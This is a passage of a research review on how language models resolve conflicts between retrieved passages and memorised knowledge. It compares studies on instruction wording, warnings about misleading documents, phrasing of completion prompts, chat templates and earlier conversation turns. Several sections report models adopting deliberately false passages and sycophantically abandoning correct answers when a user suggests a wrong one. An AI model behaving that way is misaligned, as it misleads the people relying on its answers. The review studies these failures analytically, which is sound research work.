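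Scoring accounts for a smaller part of the gap. Sun and colleagues count every answer other than the expected one as wrong. Based on the inferred counts, Jeripity Venkata's own-knowledge results under that rule would be 77% for GPT-5.5, 61% for Claude and 45% for Gemini. These are below the 88% to 94% that the published rates imply, although many of the missing answers may come from facts the models never knew. GPT-5.5's 77% is still far above GPT-5.2's 33.7%.

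The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Telling the model which source to use works very well when the passage only asserts its answer and that answer is a name, but much less well when the passage argues for its answer. Passages that argue for an answer are closer to what a search step would return.

### Weak, neutral and strong wording

When a model ignores an instruction, an obvious response is to word it more forcefully. Sun and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B. The weak version began "Try to answer based on", the neutral version "Answer the question based only on", and the strong version "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". The weak version also differs in meaning, because it lacks the word "only" and so does not exclude the other source.

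| Wording | Average score, Mistral-7B | Average score, OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 45.66 | 45.21 |
| Neutral | 46.49 | 44.52 |
| Strong | 49.48 | 30.83 |

Strong wording raised Mistral's score slightly and lowered OLMo's by almost 14 points. Sun and colleagues do not explain or break down OLMo's drop, so it could come from refusals, malformed answers or wrong choices of source.

The Mistral averages combine 16 scores, from four tasks with four kinds of passage each. When the scores are averaged by task, strong wording made little difference on the passage-only task, where the means were 56.0 for weak wording, 57.9 for neutral and 56.1 for strong. On the own-knowledge task, the mean rose from 26.7 with neutral wording to 33.5 with strong wording. Accuracy on that task rose by 8.5 points when the passage agreed with the model and by 7.8 points when it was a plausible contradiction. The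 similar gain where there was no conflict suggests that strong wording improved something other than resistance to the passage, perhaps the format of the answers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the wording changes the absolute scores but not the pattern across tasks and passages. This is true of Mistral's own-knowledge task, where the four kinds of passage keep the same order at all three strengths. In the other tasks, some neighbouring conditions swap order, mostly by a point or two. Mistral's passage-only scores differ by much more than that between this experiment and the main one.

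| Passage-only task, Mistral-7B | Agreeing | Plausible | Plausible with reasons | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak wording | 43.69 | 57.79 | 69.34 | 53.16 |
| Neutral wording | 44.76 | 57.52 | 71.52 | 57.90 |
| Strong wording | 46.39 | 53.85 | 70.03 | 54.20 |
| Main experiment | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |

In the main experiment, Mistral did best when the passage agreed with its memory, a result central to the argument that memory interferes with passage-only answers. The strength experiment was meant to support this result but contradicts it for this model and task, with agreeing passages giving the lowest score at every strength. The 2026 conference version of *Task Matters* also reports both sets of figures, without explaining the difference. The choice of metric cannot explain the reversal, because both metrics in the main experiment give nearly the same numbers for this task.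 The prompts or the sample of items may have differed, or one table may contain an error.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests whether a model's final answer changes when the experimenter edits an intermediate reasoning structure, using three levels of instruction. Here too, more forceful wording added little once the prompt had mentioned possible edits and named the structure as the preferred source. On one collection of fact-checking questions, the score of Gemma-2 2B, a very small model, rose from 0.14 to 0.33 with a detailed instruction and fell back to 0.13 with the most detailed one. The scores of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, hardly changed with the level of instruction. Sun and colleagues tested the strength of the wording only on small models, so it is unclear how capital letters and "MUST" affect large models when a passage contradicts their memory.

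### Warnings that a document may be wrong

Many prompts let the model use the passage but warn that it may be unreliable, which leaves some of the decision to the model. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt of this kind as a baseline for their method, Context-Driven Decomposition. They used 2,250 questions with passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered to be misleading, and the same model answered the questions.

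| Prompt | Accuracy with altered passages |
|---|---|
| No passage | 44.7% |
| Answer based on the passage | 63.0% |
| Label the passage for relevance, support and conflict, then answer | 67.0% |
| Conflict-aware instruction | 73.5% |
| Context-Driven Decomposition | 78.1% |

The conflict-aware instruction tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, treating the passage as the main evidence if it is consistent with well-established facts. If the two conflict, the model should prefer whichever is more reliable "instead of blindly following the retrieved context". Context-Driven Decomposition also has the model write out the passage's answer, its own answer, whether they conflict, which claim causes the conflict, and a resolution. The conflict-aware instruction achieved about 70% of the improvement without these steps.

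The improvement was limited to certain alterations. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 79.3% when the passage had a swapped name and from 56.0% to 75.4% when it had a logical contradiction, but it barely changed for altered dates (68.8% to 70.0%) or added distracting evidence (68.8% to 69.2%). These scores also measure reliance on the passage imperfectly. The model did better with an altered passage than with none, so the alterations must often have left useful information in place, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

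The labelling prompt made the model state whether the passage contradicted its prior knowledge but gave no rule for what to do next, and it gained only 4 points. Noticing a conflict evidently isn't enough for the model to resolve it. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found the same problem with no warning in the prompt. In their multiple-choice tests, five models, including GPT-5.4, mentioned the conflict in only about a third of their answers. Models that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the memorised answer, but some, especially Gemini and Qwen models, pointed out the conflict and still chose the false answer. The models mentioned conflicts least often on the psychology questions, where the false passages also misled them most.

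Telling a model to check the passage can backfire if the prompt also gives the passage priority. Lai and Huang's checking instruction, under which o4-mini adopted most of the false answers, tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, consistent and relevant. A fluent false passage passes all three checks, and the instruction then makes it the "primary basis" for the answer. Lai and Huang also wrote a warning prompt, which tells the model that the passage may be "deliberately misleading" and that its own knowledge takes precedence.

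The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer on questions it had answered correctly with no passage. The balanced prompt asks the model to use both sources and give the answer it believes correct. The rates for the checking prompt are the balanced prompt's rates plus the published changes.

| Model | Balanced prompt | Checking prompt with passage priority | Warning prompt with knowledge priority |
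|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |

The warning prompt worked best of the three for every model, but GPT-4.1 mini still gave the false answer on more than half of the questions it could answer without a passage, even after being explicitly told to trust its own knowledge. The questions asked for free-form answers about recent events, and the passages were fluent, so failures to follow such an instruction are not limited to multiple-choice or contested questions.

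The results also help explain DeepSeek V3's poor showing in the experiment by Jeripity Venkata. Under the warning prompt, DeepSeek adopted the false answer on 29.8% of the questions it could answer on its own and on 68.6% of those it couldn't. The prompt allows cautious use of the passage when the model has no answer of its own, so adopting the false answer in those cases doesn't violate the instruction. Some of the 63 passage answers in the earlier experiment may likewise come from questions the model couldn't answer on its own.

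Lai and Huang separated the effect of checking from that of priority by adding a prompt that gave the passage priority without requesting a check. On 902 questions about events after the models' training data ended, this prompt raised adoption of the false answer in all five models. Adoption was lower with the checking prompt than with priority alone. For o4-mini, the rate went from 82.3% with the balanced prompt to 97.3% with priority alone and 95.6% with the check, and for Llama 4 Maverick it went from 90.7% to 96.7% and then to 79.2%. Checking therefore seems to help somewhat, and the priority rule causes the harm.

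The models could rarely answer the questions in this comparison from memory. On the larger set that these 902 come from, accuracy with no passage was at most 10%, so the separate effects of checking and priority on a genuine conflict remain untested. The prompts also differ in other respects, such as when the model should abstain, and Lai and Huang note that the comparison does not isolate single instructions. *MisleadQA* (2026) has the same problem because its passage-faithful instruction changes the use of the passage, the use of outside knowledge and abstention together.

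Permission to use prior knowledge has even less effect than a warning. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave models facts from a knowledge graph and allowed them to use their own knowledge as well, but the fact needed for the answer was wrong. On questions that the models answered correctly without these facts, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. Llama's low score came mostly from abstaining rather than repeating the false fact, as it gave a wrong answer on only about a fifth of these items. When the models first wrote notes on what they knew about the supplied facts, the scores rose to 67.0% for Qwen and 32.2% for Llama.

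However, having a model write down what it knows doesn't always stop it from adopting a false answer from the passage. Lai and Huang selected 31 questions about later events that o4-mini had answered correctly with no passage and with the balanced prompt, but falsely with the checking prompt. They then asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and answer. It gave the false answer to 27 of the 31 questions, and its explanations didn't mention the answer it had given without the passage. This rate isn't typical, because the questions were chosen for the model's earlier failures, but the passage had apparently affected even the model's account of what it knew.

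Warnings can also make a model less likely to use accurate documents. Lai and Huang's warning prompt mostly avoided this problem. With true passages about events before the training cutoff, it changed accuracy by less than a point in every model, whereas the checking prompt cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained. On events after the cutoff, where a model needs the document most, the warning prompt lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 2.5 points. Context-Driven Decomposition caused a much larger drop, from 84.9% to 67.2% on unaltered passages. Chen and colleagues give no such figure for the simpler conflict-aware instruction, so its gain of 10.5 points on altered passages may have come with a loss on unaltered ones that they did not measure.

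A similar trade-off occurs when the documents disagree with one another. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) compares a plain prompt with one that describes the possible kinds of conflict between search results. The longer prompt raised the score from 36.2 to 69.8 where the sources held conflicting opinions, but lowered it from 78.4 to 71.0 where they did not conflict. If most searches return documents that agree, a prompt like this could make answers worse overall, even though it would do well on a test containing only conflicts.

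## Question wording in plain-text completion prompts

The wording of a prompt can change which source a model uses even if the prompt contains no instruction. When a model continues plain text, a small change to the question can take it from almost never giving the memorised answer to almost always giving it. Most of the evidence comes from tests about capital cities, such as the Polish example.

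### One template and the search for mechanisms

Yu and colleagues used the question-and-answer form of that example for all their prompts. They wanted to know what inside a model decides the outcome, and a fixed prompt with two easily recognised answers suits that purpose. They first found that models gave the memorised capital more often when the country or the false city was common in the training text, and when the model was larger.

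They then examined Pythia-1.4B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in the prompt to the current position. They calculated whether each head's output favoured the memorised city or the city in the prompt, and picked out one "memory head" and one "in-context head". Multiplying the memory head's signal by −0.7 raised passage answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

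This suggested that researchers could control a model's choice of source with a tiny intervention, and others adopted the idea. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), for example, removes heads of one kind or the other to steer a model towards its memory or the prompt. But researchers identify these heads from the model's behaviour on particular prompts, so the heads may matter only for prompts of that kind. When Yu and colleagues applied the same settings to CounterFact prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by", both memorised and passage answers became less common. Both the facts and the wording had changed, but they suspected the facts were responsible, because the memory head mostly promoted geographical words. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that two of the four strongest "context heads" for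 one-sentence conflicts favoured the memorised answer when the false passage was longer and more coherent.

Other studies of mechanisms use a fixed format in which the prompt gives a false sentence, then repeats it without the last word. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts like "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". This small change from the question-and-answer form reverses the result for some models.

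### The same conflict in five wordings

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how far the 2023 findings depend on the model and the template. They used 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including base and post-trained versions: seven Pythia, four GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 and nine Ministral-3. They rebuilt the capitals test with 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries, leaving out pairs where the "false" city was also a correct answer. They added five other kinds of fact: athletes' sports (532 items), book authors (500), company headquarters (500), company founders (203) and official languages (193).

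They classified answers in two ways. The first looks for either city in the first ten tokens that the model generates. The second skips generation and compares the probabilities of the two cities:

answer = whichever of {memorised, passage} has the higher log P(city | prompt)

If a model gave Warsaw a probability of 3% and London 2%, the second method would record a memorised answer, although the model would probably have generated something else. Across models, the shares of memorised answers measured by the two methods are closely correlated (about 0.98), but the correlation is weaker for passage answers (0.73), mainly because generated text sometimes contains a third answer.

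For the wording test, they kept the false statement fixed and changed only what followed it.

| Template | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A: |
| Bare | The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is |
| Possessive | The capital of Poland is London. Poland's capital is |
| Learned | The capital of Poland is London. I learned that the capital of Poland is |
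| Of course | The capital of Poland is London. Of course, the capital of Poland is |

Each model answered 2,000 prompts under each template. Under the question-and-answer template, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital 0.0% of the time and Qwen3-32B 2.1%. Under the "Of course," template, the rates were 95.0% and 95.2%. If tested with only the original template, these models would appear to have almost no resistance to a false statement.

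The next table shows the gap between each model's highest and lowest share of memorised answers across the five templates.

| Family | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.6 to 16.4 |
| Pythia | 22.6 (160M) to 89.8 (12B) |
| Qwen3, base | 83.3 (1.7B), 91.5 (8B), 71.5 (14B) |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 92.7 (4B), 94.3 (8B), 95.0 (14B), 93.0 (32B) |
| Ministral-3, largest gap by version | Base 81.3 (8B), Instruct 67.4 (3B), Reasoning 82.4 (14B) |

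These gaps are between the two most extreme templates for each model, so they overstate the effect of a typical rewording. Still, the GPT-2 models' results changed least, so sensitivity to phrasing is not limited to small or old models.

The small gaps for GPT-2 may partly reflect missing knowledge, as with the book authors. Missing knowledge can't fully explain them, though, since the largest GPT-2 model is in the size range where models recalled at least 85% of capitals with no false statement present. GPT-2 is also sometimes sensitive to wording. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-2 small, the smallest version, on prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It gave the true answer to only 5.0% of them. When they changed the second sentence to "What company developed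 iPhone? Answer:", the figure rose to 49.8%.

This is a larger change than any GPT-2 model showed on capitals, and it goes in the opposite direction to Qwen3-14B, which gave the memorised answer far more often when finishing a repeated sentence (71.0%) than when answering a question (0.0%). The two experiments differ in more than the model. Dotsinski and colleagues kept only items that GPT-2 small answered correctly without the false statement, and the question version had 4,329 items, while the repeated-sentence version had 6,098. Many of their items also contain the true answer in the product's name, as in "Honda Aviator", which favours the memorised answer in a way that a country's name rarely does. Even so, there is clearly no general rule that either questions or repeated sentences favour the passage.

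The result for GPT-2 small is also relevant to research on mechanisms, because asking a question raised the share of true answers about as much as a published intervention on two of the model's attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues tried that intervention on the repeated-sentence prompts, true answers rose from 5.0% to 46.2%.

All five capital templates ask for the disputed fact itself. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) also tests questions that assume the false claim and ask about something else, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva-7B, the model in that study, went along with the falsehood on 18 of 25 such prompts, but on only 3 of 25 prompts that stated the falsehood and then asked for the fact. The samples are small, but the large difference suggests that whether a model corrects a claim when asked about it does not reliably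 predict what it does when a user assumes the claim.

### Where the figures of 80 and 95 points come from

Fouilhé and colleagues state in their abstract that question phrasing can change reliance on memorised knowledge by up to 80 percentage points, but in the body they give a maximum of 95. The higher figure is for Qwen3-14B and counts memorised answers with no extra text in the prompt. The lower figure seems to come from a separate test of the Pythia models alone, which counted passage answers with and without 128 tokens of unrelated text between the statement and the question. That test found swings of at least 80 points, which the abstract apparently misreports as "up to 80" for the whole paper. A maximum of 80 is too low even for Pythia, since the 12B model moved by 89.8 points in the larger test.

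Scoring could account for some of the spread. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 templates and concluded that much reported sensitivity to prompts comes from comparing probabilities or matching answers too rigidly, because both methods miss correct answers that are worded differently. Fouilhé and colleagues rely on these two methods. The choice of method or sample seems to matter here. Qwen3-32B gave the memorised answer about 12% of the time under the question-and-answer template on the full set of capitals, scored from generated text, compared with 2.1% in the wording test.

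But a 10-point discrepancy is small next to a 93-point swing. Capitals also have few alternative names, so missed paraphrases are a much smaller problem than in open-ended tasks. Scoring might change the exact size of the effect on Qwen3, but it is very unlikely to account for the whole effect.

### Text between the statement and the question

Fouilhé and colleagues also changed the layout of the prompt. In one test, they inserted a paragraph about plant cells that mentioned no country or city between the false statement and the question. Fluent passages that argued for the false answer made every model more likely to give it, and the plant-cell paragraph was meant as a control for them. If those passages work because of what they argue, the plant-cell paragraph should have little effect.

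On Pythia-2.8B, however, 128 tokens of plant biology raised passage answers from 29% to 93%. For comparison, the researchers filled the same space with true statements about the capitals of other countries. They also repeated all three versions with a negated statement, "The capital of Poland is not London." The first number in each table cell is the percentage of prompts on which the model gave the city in the statement a higher probability than the true capital, and the second is the same percentage with the negated statement.

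| Pythia model | Nothing in between | Plant biology | Other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 / 97 | 93 / 94 | 70 / 76 |
| 410M | 89 / 81 | 90 / 84 | 49 / 46 |
| 1B | 84 / 68 | 70 / 51 | 52 / 40 |
| 1.4B | 47 / 27 | 95 / 83 | 34 / 26 |
| 2.8B | 29 / 9 | 93 / 64 | 41 / 20 |
| 6.9B | 54 / 23 | 81 / 52 | 36 / 24 |
| 12B | 51 / 9 | 62 / 26 | 31 / 19 |

The biology paragraph raised the first number in all four models above 1B, though by only 11 points in the largest. The statements about other capitals lowered it in every model except 2.8B. These statements may work like the factual demonstrations discussed earlier, since each gives a correct capital, but they also surround the false city with competing names. The effect of a Wikipedia description of the country asked about is unclear, because the paper's main text reports fewer passage answers but an appendix reports no apparent influence.

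The biology paragraph does not have the same effect in other model families. The same 128 tokens raised passage answers by 22.8 points in the 8B reasoning version of Ministral-3 and by 18.2 in Qwen3-1.7B, but lowered them by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 in the 3B base version of Ministral-3. Many other Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models also shifted towards answering from memory. Irrelevant text also has mixed effects when there is no conflict. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) finds that unrelated text makes models less likely to reproduce memorised training passages in some settings and more likely in others.

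The position of the paragraph matters as well as its content. Pythia-2.8B gave the passage answer 92.5% of the time when the biology text came between the statement and the question, but only 40.7% of the time when the same text came at the start of the prompt and the statement came immediately before the question. The total length was the same, so length alone cannot explain the increase. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that the result is also hard to reconcile with the simple account that the model copies whatever it read most recently, because the statement had less influence when it was closer to the question. When the filler consisted of other capitals, the statement usually had the least influence in the middle. With 512 tokens of such filler, Pythia-1.4B gave the passage answer on 7.8% of prompts when the statement was in the middle and on 29.6% when it came first.

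### Negated and repeated statements

The negated statements show that a model can favour the "passage answer" even when the passage denies it. If the prompt says that the capital of Poland is not London, London contradicts both the prompt and the model's memory. Pythia-160M nevertheless favoured the named city on 97% of prompts, about the same as when the statement affirmed it. This model seems to respond to the city's name and hardly at all to the rest of the sentence. Pythia-12B did much better, favouring the named city on 51% of prompts with affirmative statements and 9% with negated ones.

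The biology paragraph weakened the effect of the negation in the larger models. With the paragraph in place, Pythia-2.8B favoured the city on 64% of prompts that explicitly ruled it out, so the 93% for the ordinary statement can't be taken as evidence that the model relied more on the prompt's claim. In many of those cases, it may have favoured the city only because the name had recently appeared. The scoring method allows only two answers, so some of these models might have written a third city if they had generated text freely.

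An earlier study of Pythia models also tested negation. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* scores a statement by how far it shifts the model's probabilities over all possible next words, regardless of which answer is most likely. On Pythia-6.9B, negated and ordinary statements had significantly different scores for 74% of open question types, but neither kind consistently scored higher. This is compatible with the results on capitals, because a negated statement could shift the probabilities a lot without making the named city more likely. In the same study, putting "Definitely," in front of a statement made it more influential for most yes-or-no questions but for few open ones, so expressing certainty doesn't reliably strengthen a claim.

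Repeating the statement worked far better. With two copies of "The capital of Poland is London." before the question, every Pythia model gave the passage answer on 85% to 97% of prompts, and four or eight copies added little. For Pythia-2.8B, one extra copy had about the same effect as the biology paragraph. The second copy may give the model an example of the sentence recurring unchanged, much as a counterfactual demonstration shows the model that it should copy, even though repetition adds no evidence that the claim is true.

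Fouilhé and colleagues tested position, negation and repetition only on Pythia models, which are all base models. The Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models reacted so differently to the biology paragraph that there is little reason to expect these results to hold for them.

### Why "Of course" might change the answer

The simplest explanation for the effect of "Of course," is that the model responds to the phrase's ordinary meaning. *Analyzing modal adverbs as modal particles and discourse markers* (2013), a linguistic study of the phrase, describes it as a signal of consensus in some uses and as adversative or concessive in others. After "The capital of Poland is London", it could mean "as everyone knows" or "but really", and Warsaw is the natural continuation in both cases. "I learned that" suggests that the speaker has just learned something new. With this wording, most of the Pythia models gave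 the passage answer nearly 100% of the time when the biology paragraph was present, whereas with "Of course," models of 1.4B and larger gave it 20% of the time or less. Researchers also use similar phrases when they want a model to recall a fact. The standard prompt in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which involves no conflict, is "As we all know, the capital of X is".

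On this reading, the wording changes which answer is appropriate, as it does when the question asks for Bob's opinion. A swing of 95 points would then not be a sign of instability, since a person would also give different answers to different questions.

However, this accounts for only part of the swing. "Of course, the capital of Poland is" adds a phrase to the original template and also replaces the question with an unfinished sentence. The bare template makes only the second change, and it raised Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers from 0.0% to 71.0%. Adding "Of course," accounts for the remaining 24 points. Most of the headline effect on this model therefore doesn't come from signalling common knowledge. The repeated sentence in the bare template could be read as a correction of the first, though that reading is much less obvious.

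Alternatively, models may respond to surface patterns in their training text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 expressions of certainty or doubt to trivia questions with no false passage. GPT-3 was sometimes less accurate with confident phrases than with doubtful ones, which would be unexpected if it took the phrases at face value. On one set of questions, "I'm certain it's" gave 42% accuracy and "I would need to double check but maybe it's" gave 56%. On capital cities, "We realize it's" gave 14%, while many other phrases gave perfect scores. In a large collection of training text, they found that expressions of certainty tended to appear in questions and expressions of doubt in answers, so the model may have been imitating the kind of text that usually follows each phrase.

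The effects of the opening words tested by Dotsinski and colleagues are also hard to predict from the words' meaning. Replacing "Redefine:" with "Fact Check:" made GPT-2 small slightly less likely to give the true answer (3.4% compared with 5.0%), although the phrase should make a reader more skeptical. The rate was 1.9% with "Review:" and 6.4% with "Assess:". These are small differences on a very weak model. A larger model may well make better use of such words, and the results for "Of course," would fit that.

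Simple copying doesn't explain the Qwen3 results either. The bare and "Of course," templates repeat the opening of the false sentence word for word, so copying should produce the false city most often with them. But Qwen3-14B gave the memorised capital far more often with both templates than with the question.

A third possibility is that a model can recall a fact through some wordings and not others. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught Pythia-410M the capitals of fictional countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." The model could then complete "The capital of X is" 99.5% of the time and "I know that the capital of X is" 98.7% of the time, but "X's capital is" only 3.9% and "The capital of X:" only 2.4%. Recall depended most on how many of the last words before the answer matched the training sentence. A second model learned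 the same capitals from the same sentences, but had first seen other countries' capitals in five different forms, including questions. It completed the version with the colon 99.3% of the time.

If something similar happens with real capitals, the question-and-answer template could produce few memorised answers because "A:" is a weaker cue for recall than "The capital of Poland is". This explanation is plausible for small models and obscure facts, but less so for Qwen3-14B, whose training data must have included the capitals of well-known countries in many wordings, including questions. The results for the possessive template also count against it, at least for Pythia. Without the biology paragraph, Pythia strongly favoured the memorised capital with that template, although it was one of the hardest wordings for the model that had learned only from statements.

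Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features of language cause the variation, and their design can't separate the three explanations. They measured how well each model recalls capitals without a false statement using only the bare form. Repeating this with the other four templates would show whether some wordings simply make recall harder. Comparing "Of course," with a neutral opening of the same length in the question-and-answer form would show how much of the effect comes from the phrase and how much from replacing the question with an unfinished sentence.

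## Chat formats, system prompts and earlier turns

The wording tests in the previous section used plain text, but most people use language models through chat. Before the model reads a conversation, software converts the list of messages into one long text using a chat template. This text ends with a marker, and the model writes its reply after it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers put their post-training examples into this format, so the finished model is adapted to it. Many templates exist, and they use different markers.

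*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for Llama 2. The plain prompt contains an instruction to extract the answer from the documents, three documents about Batman, and a question about who played the Penguin in the TV series. The chat version keeps the same words and adds only markers that set off the instruction as a system message and close the user's turn after the word "Answer:". The base model, given the plain prompt, correctly answered "Burgess Meredith". The chat model, given the template, answered "Danny DeVito", whom the first document mentions in connection with a film. This is a single example, and the two prompts went to different models, so it is weak evidence that the template changed the answer.

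### Post-trained models on raw text

A raw completion prompt resembles the text that a base model learned to continue. A post-trained model has more recently learned from text that a chat template divides into messages with markers, so a prompt without those markers is unusual input for it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that leaving out the template consistently lowered instruction-tuned models' scores on maths problems.

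Fouilhé and colleagues nevertheless used raw text to measure whether post-training makes models rely more on memory or on the prompt. They compared each post-trained model with the base model of the same size. The table gives the average change in the share of memorised answers, in percentage points.

| Post-trained models | World capitals | Book authors | Official languages | All six kinds of fact |
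|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10.0 | −11.4 | −31.8 | −12.7 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41.4 | +38.0 | +10.0 | +20.9 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −13.8 | +4.5 | −18.1 | −5.0 |

Post-training therefore did not consistently raise or lower memorised answers, and even within one family the effect varied widely by model and question type. On capitals, memorised answers rose by 5.2 points in Qwen3-8B and fell by 26.2 in Qwen3-14B. On book authors, they fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 7.2 in Qwen3-14B.

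They left out the templates to separate the effect of the training from that of the format. This is a good reason if the question is how post-training changed a model's response to one particular text. But the results don't measure how often Ministral-3 Instruct repeats a false statement in a chat.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of whether models can follow a character's false beliefs, acknowledges having the same problem. Its main experiment gave base and instruction-tuned models identical prompts, which could have disadvantaged the instruction-tuned ones, so a follow-up retested 21 of them in their own chat templates. A similar second run of the capitals test would have added a more realistic comparison while keeping the controlled one.

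These results also call for caution because the ten-token limit on generated answers leaves reasoning models no room to reason, as Fouilhé and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, the comparison on capitals used only the question-and-answer template, under which Qwen3-14B almost never gives the memorised answer. With a different question template, the effect of post-training might have been smaller or reversed.

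### The same items with and without a template

Few studies compare the two formats directly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) came closest to a conflict test in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. They tested 13 base and post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with and without a one-sentence claim such as "I think the answer is B". They tested every model in both formats, using the template of a related post-trained model for each base model.

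Instead of only counting changed answers, Yao and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred its own answer and how far the claim reduced that preference:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(claimed answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

A model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead of the model's own answer. A push of 3 is enough to overcome a lead of 2, but not a lead of 6. Two models can therefore respond equally strongly to a claim and still differ greatly in how often they repeat it. Similarly, in an ordinary conflict test, two models can respond equally strongly to a passage and still differ greatly in how often they follow it.

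Yao and colleagues conclude that the template neither creates nor removes the tendency to follow a claim. For base models, it changed the claim's effect by at most 1.3 units on this logarithmic scale. Post-trained models also responded to claims in both formats. However, in a separate test of larger models, the user's claim in plain text reduced Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's lead of 10.4 by only 0.75.

But the two formats could still give different passage-following rates. The template raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's typical lead from 5–8 to 14–16. A lead of 15 corresponds to odds of about three million to one, so a claim that changes this model's answer in plain text could easily fail to do so in a chat. Llama-3.1-Instruct, however, had similar leads in both formats. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of leaving out the template for each model.

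These were single-sentence claims about multiple-choice questions, with no retrieved document. Cuconasu and colleagues used retrieved documents but didn't construct conflicts. They compared base models, post-trained models without a template, and the same post-trained models with one. The table lists their accuracy on TriviaQA in that order.

| Model | One document (%) | Ten documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
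| Llama 2 7B | 55.9 / 32.6 / 23.4 | 63.9 / 49.0 / 25.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 / 4.1 / 16.5 | 65.1 / 58.6 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7 / 48.9 / 45.9 | 65.9 / 60.6 / 58.3 |

The template lowered accuracy in every case except Llama 3 with one document. In that case, the model without its template had failed to follow the prompt and produced random text. Testing a post-trained model on raw text can therefore badly misrepresent its performance.

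Truncation may explain some of these drops, so they don't show that the template made models rely less on the documents. Cuconasu and colleagues cut off replies after at most 50 tokens on TriviaQA and 15 on Natural Questions, and found that models wrote longer replies with the template, despite the instruction to be brief. An opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses up much of a 15-token limit. On Natural Questions with five documents, the template reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 19.2% to 0.5%, and truncation is a more plausible explanation for a drop that large than a change in the use of evidence.

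*As a Language Model* (2026), which also runs models with and without their templates, cites Cuconasu and colleagues as finding that the template changes how much models rely on retrieved text. Cuconasu and colleagues' accuracy figures are weak support for this. Their evidence on memory is more direct, but it mostly compares base and post-trained models. The base version of Llama 2 often answered correctly from memory when the documents lacked the answer, even though the prompt told it to say that the answer was missing. The post-trained version did this less often, even after the researchers removed that instruction.

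### An earlier answer in the conversation

A chat can also contain the model's own earlier answer. Jeripity Venkata tested whether this makes a model less willing to accept a false sentence. The experiment had three versions, which the Polish example can illustrate.

In the first version, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. The second version put a reminder of the answer the model had given when it had no passage at the start of the same message, which read "You said 'Warsaw'. Now: The capital of Poland is London" and then repeated the question. The third version was a conversation. The user's first message asked for the capital, the assistant's message contained the model's own answer, and the user's next message contained "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again. None of the versions had a system prompt.

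| Model | Sentence alone | After "You said X" | After its own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said did not change its passage-following rate, but placing the answer in an earlier assistant turn lowered the rate by 14 points. Jeripity Venkata suggests that models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude treat "You said X" as another claim from the user, but treat an answer in the assistant's own turn as a real commitment. DeepSeek responded to both versions. Llama responded to the reminder, but its 2.5-point rise when the answer was in an earlier turn is too small to mean much.

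However, the conversation changes more than the position of the answer. It also adds "New source disagrees", which alerts the model to the conflict and attributes the false sentence to a source, and it asks the question twice. Any of these changes could have made GPT-5.5 more cautious. Adding the same words to the single message would have been a simple control. Without it, the 14 points measure the combined effect of all the changes.

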